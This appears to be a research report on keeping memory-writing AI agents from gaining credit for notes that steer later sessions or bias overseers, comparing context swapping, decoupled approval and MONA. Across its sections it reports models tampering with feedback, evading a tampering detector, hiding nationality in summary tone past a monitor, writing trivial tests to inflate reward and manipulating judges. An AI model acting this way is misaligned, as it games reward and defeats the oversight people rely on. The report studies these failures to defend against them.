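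To keep the protection, a developer would have to pass notes between separately trained versions and score each version on its own sessions. That would be expensive for large models.

### The recommender simulation

Context swapping worked less well in a more complicated simulation, in which Krueger and colleagues modeled a news recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Showing users an article makes them more interested in its topic, and users visit more often when they like their recommendations. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks, so it can become more accurate either by learning users' tastes or by making those tastes easier to predict.

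Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate and also made users' interests change faster and further. At equal accuracy, it caused more change than plain training when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below. Swapping did not noticeably reduce the change. The researchers think swapping suits this simulated environment poorly because the copies of the environment drift apart, so a recommender that has adapted to one may do badly in the next.

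Farquhar and colleagues used the same simulation to test substituted state, with 20 environments, 2,000 steps and 100 random seeds. They treated users' preferences as delicate and users' loyalty to the service as robust, on the view that a recommender may earn loyalty through good service but should not try to change tastes. The recommenders' ordinary updates stayed the same. Only the score for population-based training, which ran every ten steps, used substituted preferences. The researchers tried three substitutes:

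- The fixed state used the preferences from the start of the run.
- The policy baseline simulated how preferences would have changed under random recommendations.
- The state baseline assumed that each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more preferred at every step.

All three substitutes reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the policy baseline reduced it slightly more. Accuracy was about the same as without a substitute, so the recommenders had not simply learned less. Loyalty changed as much as before, as intended. Each substitute added less than 15% to training time.

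With context swapping, preferences drifted less at first because the recommenders learned more slowly. But the changing environments also acted as regularisation, keeping the networks from fitting one set of users too closely. Accuracy eventually improved, and drift ended up higher than without swapping. An accurate recommender shows users the same topics more often, so their interest in those topics grows faster. A developer who stopped the experiment early would have wrongly concluded that swapping reduces drift.

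For a memory-writing agent, the nearest equivalent would be to leave the training updates unchanged and use substituted memory only when choosing between versions. This would address the incentive that selection creates, but not any credit that the updates pass back to notes. The overhead would also be higher than the 15% figure, because a substitute in the simulation is a small table of numbers, whereas a language agent has to run a whole session again.

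### Drift without an incentive

The substitutes slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it. Even a recommender that chose articles at random and learned nothing caused some drift, because users in this simulation always become more interested in what they see.

Text memories can also get worse without training. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite their memories as they worked through tasks. In one experiment, GPT-5.4 updated its memory after each visual puzzle, with the correct solution available every time. Over ten runs on 33 puzzles, its average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten passes.

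The schedule of updates affected accuracy even when the information was the same. On 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could already solve, accuracy stayed at 100% when the model built a memory from all the solutions at once, but fell to 53% by the tenth round when it updated the memory after every puzzle. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses partly to rewriting that removes the conditions under which a lesson applies. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates a similar process, with repeated summaries turning a mild user preference into a strong one.

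Agents with full control over their memory also declined, although memory helped all of them at first.

| Model | Accuracy without memory | Peak with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Notes can also accumulate a bias towards harmful behaviour. Liang and colleagues had agents keep a note over ten software maintenance sessions in which the right repair was to update an outdated test. They then gave agents these notes on a benchmark whose tests contradict the specification, so that passing them requires a form of cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 74% of runs with the notes, compared with 29% without memory. The experiment did not reward cheating in the ten sessions or give the models an incentive to write harmful notes, although their developers'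 earlier training may have shaped how they write and follow notes.

A developer could separate this kind of drift from the effect of later reward by having a frozen copy of the starting model write notes for the same sessions. The frozen copy would serve the same purpose as the random recommender. Only the difference between its notes and the trained model's notes could be due to training, and some of that difference might still come from changes to the shared weights.

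### How text differs from simulated preferences

In the recommender simulation, a fixed formula determines how each recommendation changes a user's preferences, but the effect of a text note also depends on how a model interprets it. Liang and colleagues distinguish notes that state a rule too broadly from cases in which an agent applies a properly limited memory too broadly. A simulated preference has no stated limits for an agent to ignore, so these simulations provide no evidence about over-broad application. The session that loads a substituted note could misapply it even if the note is accurate.

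The simulated learners also had very few options. Krueger and colleagues kept their tests simple so that a learner would find any incentive its training exposed it to. In a harder test, a learner might pass only because it had limited ability or too little training. A language model can write a vast number of notes, so a pass in a short experiment would be much weaker evidence.

Results from weaker models may not carry over to stronger ones either. In the recommender simulation, only the more accurate learners showed the extra drift. In the cheating experiment, notes had larger effects on stronger models within the Sonnet and Opus families, but barely affected Claude Fable 5, so capability alone does not predict how much a model's notes will change its behaviour.

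## Simulation: approving a note other than the one stored

If training no longer passes later reward back to a note, the developer needs another way to score it. An overseer, either a person or a model, could judge how useful the note will be. But the overseer may have read the agent's memory, including the new note, before judging it. A user who acts as overseer may also have spent weeks working with an agent that follows its own notes. In both cases, the note can influence the overseer's judgment and so raise its score.

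*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If the assistant gets the user addicted to games, the user becomes easier to satisfy and gives higher ratings, even though they might have objected at the start.

AI overseers can be biased too, even when they can check the facts. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges tools for inspecting an agent's work, such as database queries and code execution. They then added a sentence claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict from the judge's. This overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the set of tasks. When the two Claude judges deferred to the supposed expert, they had usually investigated and reached the right conclusion first. An agent's note could easily contain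 a similar claim, such as that the user has already approved a shortcut.

### Sampling two notes

The overseer could judge each note before the system stores it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes this option for actions in general but calls it impractical, because the agent has to wait for a verdict before every action. The paper's alternative, decoupled approval, lets the agent act immediately, and the overseer judges a different action that the agent samples separately from the same policy.

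For notes, the policy-gradient version would work as follows.

1. At the end of session t, the agent samples two notes, W and K, independently and from the same context.
2. The system stores W, and later sessions load it.
3. The overseer, who may have read W by then, gives K a score d.
4. Training updates the model using d · ∇θ log πθ(K | M(t), x(t)), which makes K more likely if the score is high. W gets no credit.

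If K were always the same note as W, this would be ordinary training on approval. The overseer is supposed to consider a note's long-term effects, so the return contains only this one score. The agent therefore gets no credit for biasing verdicts on its later notes either.

Taylor's objective for ignoring a channel also uses two separate samples. Here the channel is the overseer's state of mind. The method takes less compute than rerunning sessions because it needs only one extra note per session.

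### The condition for the proof

Let δ(s, K) be the score that an unbiased overseer would give K in state s. The actual score may differ because the overseer has been influenced by s′, the state after the system stores W. Uesato and colleagues prove their results for biases that they call additive and query-independent, which means that

d = δ(s, K) + c(s′)

The shift c(s′) can be of any size and can depend on the stored note, but it must be the same whichever note the overseer judges. The expected update then splits into two parts:

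𝔼[d · ∇θ log πθ(K)] = 𝔼[δ(s, K) · ∇θ log πθ(K)] + 𝔼[c(s′)] · 𝔼[∇θ log πθ(K)]

The last term can be written as a product because the agent samples W and K independently, which makes the shift independent of K. The second factor is zero for the same reason that rewards that are already fixed cancel out of the policy gradient. This leaves the update that an unbiased overseer would produce. With ordinary approval, the term can't be factored this way because the judged note also causes the shift.

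This result covers only the average update and does not guarantee that training will reach the best policy. Uesato and colleagues can prove that training reaches the best policy only when expected approval is a concave function of the model's parameters, which is not true of large neural networks.

### The three notes under a biased overseer

Suppose storing "steer" adds 0.5 to every verdict the overseer then gives. The table shows the scores after subtracting the 0.01 penalty for writing from the judged note's score. The last row assumes the agent writes each note a third of the time, so "steer" is in memory for a third of the verdicts.

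| | Blank | Fact | Steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased overseer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Biased overseer, ordinary approval | 0 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Biased overseer, decoupled approval | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

Under ordinary approval, only "steer" benefits from the shift. The average score is 0.26, so training discourages "fact" from the first update. Under decoupled approval, all three notes gain the same 0.17 on average, and "fact" keeps its lead of 0.20 over "steer" no matter how often the agent stores "steer".

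In this example, decoupled approval passes both tests. No later reward reaches the note, and "fact" scores well above "blank".

The shift does add noise because it is present for some verdicts and absent for others. The scores have a standard deviation of about 0.24, which is more than the gap between "fact" and "steer". A developer could reduce this noise by having the overseer judge several candidate notes while the same note is in memory and subtracting the group's average. If "steer" is in memory, the three candidates score 0.50, 0.74 and 0.54, and subtracting their average removes the shift exactly. This variant is an inference from the proof and not part of the published algorithm.

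### The Q-learning version and pooled verdicts

Uesato and colleagues also adapt Q-learning, with Q(s, k) as the estimated approval for action k in state s. The agent chooses one action to carry out and another for the overseer to judge, usually picking the action with the highest estimate but sometimes a random one. It then moves the estimate for the judged action K towards the observed score:

Q(s, K) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, K) + α · d, with α = α₀ / (M(s) · π(K | s))

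Here α₀ is a constant, M(s) counts visits to state s, and π(K | s) is the probability of choosing K for judgment. Dividing by this probability makes updates larger for actions the overseer rarely judges, so on average every estimate moves at the same rate. Uesato and colleagues prove that the difference between any two estimates then converges to the true difference in approval. The estimates may all be too high, but they rank the actions correctly.

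The algorithm rarely works without the division. In a test with two actions, the good action had a true approval of 1. The other had a true approval of 0 but added 10 to the score of whichever action the overseer judged. In 98 of 100 runs with random starting estimates, the full algorithm favoured the good action more than 80% of the time. Without the division, it did so in 15 runs, and ordinary approval never did. The policy-gradient version, which needs no such correction, did so in 95.

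Without the division, the method fails because the policy changes during training. At any one moment, the agent chooses independently which action to carry out and which to submit for judgment. But while the policy prefers the bad action, the agent often picks it for both, so the overseer judges the bad action mostly when the shift is present.

A language model cannot store a separate estimate for every possible note, but a similar error could arise if a developer trained a grader on old verdicts. Suppose one version of an agent writes "steer" 10% of the time and "fact" otherwise, while a later version writes "steer" 90% of the time. The developer pools equal numbers of decoupled verdicts from the two versions. "Steer" was in memory for 82% of the verdicts on "steer" but only 18% of the verdicts on "fact". The average scores are 0.45 for "steer" and 0.33 for "fact", even though "fact" scores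 0.20 higher within each version. The developer can avoid this error by comparing only verdicts from the same version.

### Apples and movable blocks

Most reinforcement-learning simulators send the reward to the agent through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a 3D world without such a channel. All feedback passes through pairs of blocks, and the distance between the blocks in each pair represents a number, so an agent that pushes or carries a block changes the number that training uses. Moving one of the blocks corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later readings, much as a note can stay in memory for one session or many.

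In the main task, Uesato and colleagues had agents collect small apples worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 was behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. Taking the large apple ended the episode, so the best plan was to collect the small apples first. Approval came from a neural network that had learned the task from the true rewards. It scored how well an action served the task, with no added penalty for tampering.

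The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the number read from the blocks was ever off by more than 10. They compared these agents:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
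| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with feedback it cannot affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably the rate of accidents. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate. With Q-learning, the rate was higher, and it rose to 19% when the researchers left out the division by probability. Each figure averages only two training runs, but for the approval agents those runs differed by less than three percentage points.

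Most of the fall in tampering came with the switch from standard training to ordinary approval, which changed both the source of the feedback and how far ahead the agent was trained to look. Agents trained on ordinary approval did not seek out the blocks, but they threw or carried any they came across while collecting apples. Uesato and colleagues conclude that short-sighted training may be enough when opportunities to tamper are far from the path a good policy would take. But if the overseer reads the agent's memory, every note is an opportunity to influence the overseer, so decoupling should matter more for memory than it did in this simulation.

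The detector was a network trained to recognise tampering, and its output lowered the reward. It caught every previously unseen case of tampering by a standard agent. But the agent trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector. Penalising notes that a filter flags as manipulative might likewise lead to manipulative notes that the filter misses.

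In a second task, the approval network had learned to avoid tampering. All the approval-trained agents tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling, compared with 68% for agents given standard training. A further test used 1,000 randomly generated worlds, each with ten states and four actions, in which the shifts were larger than the rewards. Agents trained with decoupled policy gradients earned over 80% of the approver's return in every world, while those trained with ordinary approval did so in 35% of them.

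These experiments test whether agents corrupt accurate feedback, but leave open how to get it. The training runs lasted about 100 million steps and used far more feedback than people could provide.

### Bias that favours similar notes

Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption too strong for many real settings, because it fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score mainly when the overseer judges the same action. For example, a "steer" note might convince a user that quick, simple tasks are what matters. The user would then think more highly of other notes that recommend simple tasks, but not of a note about software settings.

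Suppose a stored "steer" adds 0.5 only to verdicts on "steer", and the agent writes "steer" with probability p. Its expected score under decoupled approval is 0.04 + 0.5p, which exceeds the 0.24 for "fact" when p is above 0.4. If the agent rarely writes "steer" at the start, training favours "fact" and the problem never appears. Uesato and colleagues similarly suggest that the method may still work when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough.

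But starting with the share of "steer" below 40% does not guarantee a good outcome. If the agent starts by writing each of the three notes a third of the time, "fact" at first scores higher than "steer", 0.24 against 0.21. Both score higher than "blank", so both become more common as "blank" disappears. With the simple policy from the earlier example, the share of "steer" then passes 40%, after which "steer" scores higher than "fact" and gradually takes over. Ordinary approval would have favoured "steer" from the start, so decoupling still helps, but how much depends on how often the agent initially writes each note.

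Studies of AI judges also suggest that a uniform shift is unlikely. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did on four of the five sets of tasks. On the fifth, software bugs with executable tests, false claims of success overturned more. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that records of an agent's procedure can move the threshold at which an AI overseer accepts its work. With pass-or-fail verdicts, a lower threshold changes the outcome only for notes that would otherwise have narrowly failed, so it could help a mediocre "steer" but not a "fact" that would pass anyway.

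In the extreme case, a stored note makes the overseer approve everything, so the verdicts carry no information about which note is better. Decoupling gives the agent no credit for writing such a note, but if the agent already writes it every time, training has no signal to remove it. Overseer fatigue causes a milder version of this problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that tired overseers may approve fluent plans without much scrutiny, and that training on those approvals can reinforce whatever discourages scrutiny.

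Memory adds another complication, because an overseer who sees W in memory may judge K by what it would add. If the agent has already stored "fact", a second copy adds nothing and scores −0.01, while "steer" still scores 0.04. These scores would then push an agent that always stored the useful fact towards "steer". The developer would have to ask the overseer how useful K would be in place of W, or hide W from the overseer.

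Hiding the stored note from the overseer also blocks the note's most direct influence. This is easy with an AI overseer that starts afresh for each verdict, but much harder with a user who has already worked with the agent while it was using that note. Decoupling is therefore most useful for human overseers, whose opinions the developer can't reset.

### Notes that persuade the overseer directly

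The overseer has to read K to judge it, so a persuasive K can get a higher score regardless of what the system has stored. In REALab, the approval network received only the agent's view and a possible action, so no text could influence it.

Suppose confident wording adds 0.3 to the verdict on "steer" whenever the overseer judges it. "Steer" then scores 0.34, ahead of "fact" at 0.24, with or without decoupling. Results from Brown and colleagues indicate what wording training might favour. One of their judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was swayed more by claims stated as fact than by requests to check something. Definite claims had more effect than hedged ones, as did claims credited to a domain expert compared with those credited to an earlier AI judge.

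A note could also combine a harmful instruction with useful information. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that training on human or AI preferences can reinforce a bias that the raters do not favour, if the model's better answers tend to contain it. In the three-note example, a note with both the fact and the steer would score 0.29 if the overseer added its two forecasts, more than the 0.24 for "fact" alone. Asking the overseer to judge each statement separately would expose the steer, but would not correct a wrong forecast.

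### Separating grades from reward in language models

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested a related separation with two language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models did a task and graded their own answers. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an external measure of accuracy.

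When its own grades set the reward, Llama-3.1-8B learned to give its summaries nearly full marks while their measured quality stayed at about 0.05. A version trained only on the external measure reached a quality of about 0.20. Grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not, so much of the inflation was overconfidence that was present even without the incentive.

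This supports the general idea that preventing an output from affecting its own reward reduces manipulation. It does not test decoupled approval, because the models did not sample a second answer for an overseer to judge. The manipulation was also very simple, since a model only had to write a higher number.

### An overseer who cannot forecast usefulness

Decoupling keeps the stored note from influencing the verdict, but it does not make the verdict better informed. If an unbiased overseer mistakenly forecasts a usefulness of 0.30 for "steer", then "steer" scores 0.29 after the penalty, and decoupled approval reliably teaches the agent to steer. Uesato and colleagues assume that approval is accurate enough that the action with the highest approval is the best one in the long run. They acknowledge that decoupling may make accurate approval harder, because the overseer has to imagine the effects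 of an action that nobody carried out. With notes, the overseer never sees a session that loaded K, so it has little chance to learn from its mistakes.

In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators give feedback on a chatbot's advice after seeing a simulated outcome, so they don't have to predict it. A developer could do the same for notes by running a trial session with K loaded and letting the overseer judge the result, but this would create a new path from the note, through a session that reads it, to the score.

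*MONA* (2025) tested a similar shortcut, which it describes as conceptually related to decoupled approval. A language model summarised loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and a frozen model decided on the loan from the summary alone. When training scored each summary by the frozen model's decision, the summarising model learned to convey nationality through tone. This worked because the frozen model's decisions responded to tone, even though it had not been trained to cooperate.

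## Language-model experiments: approving a note when it is written

The loan experiment comes from *MONA*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, who tested the frozen model as a variant to show how their method can fail. The method itself, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), keeps later sessions out of the score. Training credits each step only with the reward for that step ("myopic optimization"), and part of that reward is an overseer's forecast of how much the step will help later ("non-myopic approval"). For memory, MONA stops credit at the session boundary and adds the forecast to replace the lost signal. Unlike in decoupled approval, the overseer judges the same note that the system stores.

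### Replacing later reward with a forecast

Let s_i be the state at step i and a_i the action that the policy takes there. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximises

r(s_i, a_i) + 𝔼[r(s_{i+1}, a_{i+1}) + … + r(s_T, a_T)]

possibly with a discount on the later terms. MONA drops the later terms and maximises

r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The approval can come from a person, a hand-written rule or a model trained on human judgments, but it must not depend on the action's observed results. A developer can reuse ordinary policy-gradient code by collecting full runs, splitting them into one-step episodes and adding the approval to each step's reward.

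If the agent writes its note after finishing the session's work, r_I is just the 0.01 penalty for writing and r_A is the overseer's forecast. "Blank", "fact" and "steer" then score 0, 0.24 and 0.04, so "fact" scores highest. If the agent initially writes each note a third of the time, the average score is 0.09. "Steer" scores below the average from the first update and stays below it as the average rises, so the agent never writes "steer" more often, even early in training.

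"Fact" wins here even though the overseer does not recognise that "steer" is harmful. The paper's main claim for the method is that the overseer does not need to detect a bad strategy, as long as the strategy's first step does not look especially useful.

### What the theorem covers

Theorem 3.1 in *MONA* shows that an ordinary agent choosing a_i has a control incentive over every state and reward from step i to the end. A MONA agent has a control incentive over s_i and the two rewards for that step, but not over any later state or reward.

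The proof uses the path criterion from *Agent Incentives*. In the paper's diagram, s_i is affected by a_i, and under ordinary training a path runs to each later reward r_j:

a_i → s_i → s_{i+1} → … → s_j → r_j

Under MONA, the objective for a_i excludes the later rewards, and no arrow leads from them to anything the objective includes. The only remaining paths run from a_i through s_i to the immediate reward and the approval.

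When the agent writes a note, s_i would include the newly stored memory. The agent still has a control incentive over that text because the overseer reads it, but it has none over how the next session uses it. MONA therefore passes the test, since later reward does not reach the note.

The theorem also leaves the agent with a control incentive over the approval, which the agent can raise by writing a useful note or by misleading the overseer. The theorem assumes the approval depends only on the current step. If the overseer waits to see how a later session goes before approving the note, the diagram gains an arrow from that session to the approval, and the proof no longer applies.

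### A loan summary as a one-slot memory

In the loan experiment, a language model handles each application in two steps. It first reads the application and summarises the factors that matter. It then accepts or rejects the application based only on that summary. The summary works as a memory with a single slot, which the model writes in the first step and reads in the second.

The researchers generated the applications so that using nationality would be rewarded. They labelled an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise, then flipped 30% of the labels at random. They then made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every applicant with a "reject" label English. Cash flow therefore predicts the label 70% of the time, while nationality predicts it 100% of the time.

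A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The designers wanted the model to reach this score but not exceed it. To discourage the model from passing nationality along, they had a frozen monitor model rate from 0 to 10 how much each summary discussed or hinted at nationality, and they subtracted a tenth of that rating from the summary's reward.

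Both training methods used these rewards to train Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model. Ordinary training credited the summary with the monitor's penalty and the later decision reward, while MONA credited it with the penalty alone. The researchers ran each method with five random seeds.

| | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Decision reward | Above 0.4 | About 0.4 |
| Monitor penalty, out of 1 | Below 0.002 | Below 0.002 |
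| Decision reward after swapping nationality | Much lower | About the same |

The last row comes from a test in which the researchers changed each applicant's nationality but kept the rest of the application and the correct label the same. A model that relied entirely on nationality would get every decision wrong, and its score would fall from 1 to −1. The large drop under ordinary training shows that nationality was causing the decisions, even though the monitor found almost no trace of it in the summaries.

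The model had hidden the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone. One applicant was a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When the application listed her as Welsh, the model described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed her nationality to English, it wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income. Late in training, the model also made some summaries sound negative by noting that the application lacked information such as a credit history.

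A memory-writing agent could steer later sessions in the same way, by choosing what to emphasize in a note while keeping every statement defensible. A filter that looks for explicit instructions would miss this.

### What the loan result owes to the cut

The monitor contributed very little. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its score, so training rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid nationality in the tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training, and that this tendency shaped which strategies it tried.

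With penalties below 0.002, the reward for the summary was also nearly constant under MONA, so it did not teach the model to write informative summaries. The model already included income and expenses when asked for the relevant factors, and MONA did not change this. The result is strong evidence that stopping credit from later reward can prevent this kind of hidden message, but it provides little evidence about whether approval can teach a model to take useful notes.

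The experiment is relevant to the problem of shared weights because the same model wrote the summaries and made the decisions. In these runs, training on the decisions did not bring the hidden message back.

The researchers also gave the finished summaries to a frozen model and compared its decisions with the trained agent's. The agent trained with MONA scored about twice as high as the frozen model. It had therefore learned to make better decisions from neutral summaries, just as an agent can still learn to use its memory when credit is stopped.

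Under ordinary training, the frozen model at first did nearly as well as the agent, because the early summaries used a tone that any model of the same kind would pick up. The gap between the two later grew to about the size seen with MONA, which suggests that the writing and reading steps had adapted to each other and developed a code that worked less well on the frozen model. Ordinary training can thus produce some steering notes that work on an untrained reader and others that need a trained one.

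### Tests that the model writes for itself

In the second language-model experiment, the same kind of model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. A separate model scores whether the tests are valid and correct, but not how well they cover the problem. The code's reward depends mainly on how many of these tests it passes. The tests resemble a stored definition of finished work, so an easy set of tests has much the same effect as "relax".

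Over ten seeds, ordinary training produced a higher measured reward than MONA, but its code did worse on tests that the model never saw. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, each test supplied an already sorted list, and the code returned its input unchanged. MONA rewarded the tests only for being valid and correct, and its agent then wrote code that did sort.

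This experiment is a stronger test of approval than the loan task because the score for the agent's tests measured part of what makes them useful. But the score did not reward coverage, so the MONA agent had no direct incentive to write thorough tests, even though it had no reason to write narrow ones.

The model's earlier training had left little room for improvement on such problems, so the researchers created an artificial starting point by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They acknowledge that this prompt probably affected what the model explored.

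### Longer horizons and worse forecasts

The researchers used a small simulated world to vary how far into the future training counted rewards. An agent on a four-by-four grid earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode once it detects a box going in, so the intended result is one box in the hole. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box, then push both boxes into the hole for a total reward of 2. To set the approval values, the researchers calculated how much reward a policy that behaves as intended would earn from each state.

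With this approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, it became more likely to block the camera. In a variant where blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the hack appeared only at longer horizons. To take advantage of this, a developer would need to know how many steps the shortest hack takes, and the researchers expect that in practice nobody will know.

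An intermediate version of MONA uses measured rewards for a fixed number of steps and the overseer's forecasts after that. Suppose a note stays in memory for ten sessions and training uses measured rewards for the first k. "Steer" scores 0.20 higher than "fact" in each measured session and 0.20 lower in each forecast session, so "fact" gets the higher total if k is below 5. If the note lasts for only one session, measuring that session is enough to give "steer" the higher total.

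The researchers also added random errors to the approval. With larger errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but there was still a horizon at which it performed well without hacking. Without approval, it also needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it avoided the hack better than with very noisy approval.

Random errors in the overseer's verdicts on notes average out over training, but a fixed misjudgement of each kind of note does not. If these fixed errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the overseer has about an 8% chance of ranking "steer" above "fact". With a standard deviation of 0.2, the chance is about 24%. An agent that can word a steer in thousands of ways will probably find some wordings that the overseer overrates.

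In another test, the researchers started training from an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA removed the habit in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. They showed the best of three runs, but all three looked similar. This matters for memory because a rerun with substituted memory, or a cut without approval, gives an agent that already writes harmful notes no signal to stop. MONA gives that signal if the overseer rates those notes below the alternatives. Getting the ratings right seems difficult, since the ratings of notes in the experiments by Liang and colleagues were unreliable.

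### Why a frozen reader brings the hack back

A developer who doubts an overseer's forecasts of how useful a note will be might prefer to measure its usefulness. They can give each note to a frozen reader, a copy of a model that is not updated during training, and use the reader's result as the approval. Training still stops at the note, and the reader cannot learn a private code.

In the loan task, the hidden message quickly returned when a frozen model's decisions served as the approval, and the swap test confirmed that those decisions depended on nationality. The message did not return when a language model rated the summaries without seeing any decision.

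Freezing the reader is not enough, as the three-note example shows. The grader gives 0.9 to a session that does the easier task, whether or not the model that followed "steer" was still in training. If the frozen reader uses notes as a normal session would, the scores are again 0.40, 0.69 and 0.89. Freezing would lower the score only for a steer that the reader had to learn to decode. With such a note, the frozen reader would still score 0.40, and the note would score 0.39 after the penalty.

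A more sceptical reader might help. Suppose the reader always uses "fact" but follows "steer" only with probability q, and otherwise works as if the memory were blank. "Steer" then scores 0.39 + 0.5q, which is below the 0.69 for "fact" when q is below 0.6. But training can search for wordings of "steer" that work on this reader. If the reader follows nineteen of twenty wordings 30% of the time and the last one 80% of the time, the nineteen score 0.54, but the last scores 0.79 and beats "fact". Because the reader is frozen, it never learns to follow that wording less often. Regularly replacing it with a newer copy of the agent could let it learn, but would also let writer and reader develop a code together.

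The safety of a frozen reader depends on the score it produces. If the grader measured true value, "steer" would score 0.19 and the reader could do no harm, but ordinary training would not favour "steer" under that grader either. Freezing the reader therefore protects against private codes, but preventing open steering requires a grader whose scores the note cannot inflate.

A developer could still use a frozen reader to check whether the notes were useful, while the overseer's forecast supplied the reward. The developer would have to keep the reader's score out of both the training updates and model selection.

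### How much the approval depends on outcomes

*MONA* lists six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The second column applies each to memory.

| How the overseer sets the approval | Equivalent for a note |
|---|---|
| Predicts how it would finish the task itself | Would this note help me do the next session's work? |
| Predicts the action's value if the agent continues | How much should this note help the agent's next session? |
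| Delegates the prediction to a stronger forecaster | A prediction market or a larger model estimates the benefit |
| Finishes the task itself and scores the result | A trusted or frozen reader runs the next session |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent runs a trial session with the note |
| Uses the real outcome | Ordinary training |

The researchers expect the second option to be right in many cases, because judging a plan is often easier than making and carrying it out. Their main experiments used this kind of approval.

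The third option can still reward a steer, even though it involves no later session. Suppose the overseer asks traders in a prediction market how well a loan decision will score. Some traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why they predicted a high score.

With notes, the danger depends on what the forecaster predicts. A forecaster that perfectly predicts the next session's measured reward will forecast a gain of 0.30 for "fact" and 0.50 for "steer". After the penalty, "steer" scores higher, at 0.49 to 0.29. A forecaster that perfectly predicts true value will forecast 0.30 for "fact" and −0.20 for "steer", so "fact" scores far higher. The overseer in the original example is less accurate than the first forecaster but safer, because it tries to predict how much good the note will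 do. Training a forecaster on the scores of past sessions would tend to produce one that predicts measured reward.

Two proofs in the paper have the same implication, although they concern capability. They show that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the reward an optimal policy would go on to collect, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the reward the expert would go on to collect. Both proofs measure success by the reward function as written. If that function overrates the easier task, the optimal policy under it writes "steer", and approval that perfectly forecasts reward will teach the agent to do the same. In the camera world, the researchers avoided this by calculating approval from the intended reward, which a developer of memory agents would not have.

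### Approval from a learned model

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) includes MONA among the methods for addressing deception by agents. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested whether a learned model could supply the approval in the camera world.

Heath first checked the original contrast between ordinary training and MONA using results that the DeepMind team had released. With a standard policy-gradient algorithm, the agent given ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The agent trained with MONA never blocked the camera and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. This check confirmed the figures in the released data but did not include a new full-length training run.

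The new experiments replaced the exact approval with two simple classifiers. One predicted the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, and the other predicted the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second. The best agent trained with this approval never hacked, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of cases.

This could mean that learned approval is safe but uninformative, or that training was too short for the agent to learn either the task or the hack. The runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single seed. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The study did not include the two language-model tasks.

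In memory, the same pattern would be an agent that never steers because it writes hardly anything useful. It would look safe until longer training or a better approval model made it more capable. The second classifier also needs examples of hacks, which weakens one of MONA's advantages, that the overseer doesn't need to recognise hacks.

### Costs and limits

MONA does not prevent reward hacks that take a single step. In the test-writing task, the agent could write code that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. This hack does not depend on the earlier step, so the reward for the code-writing step can reinforce it. In this task, a penalty for long code removed the incentive to use it. The equivalent for memory is a note that wins approval by persuading the overseer.

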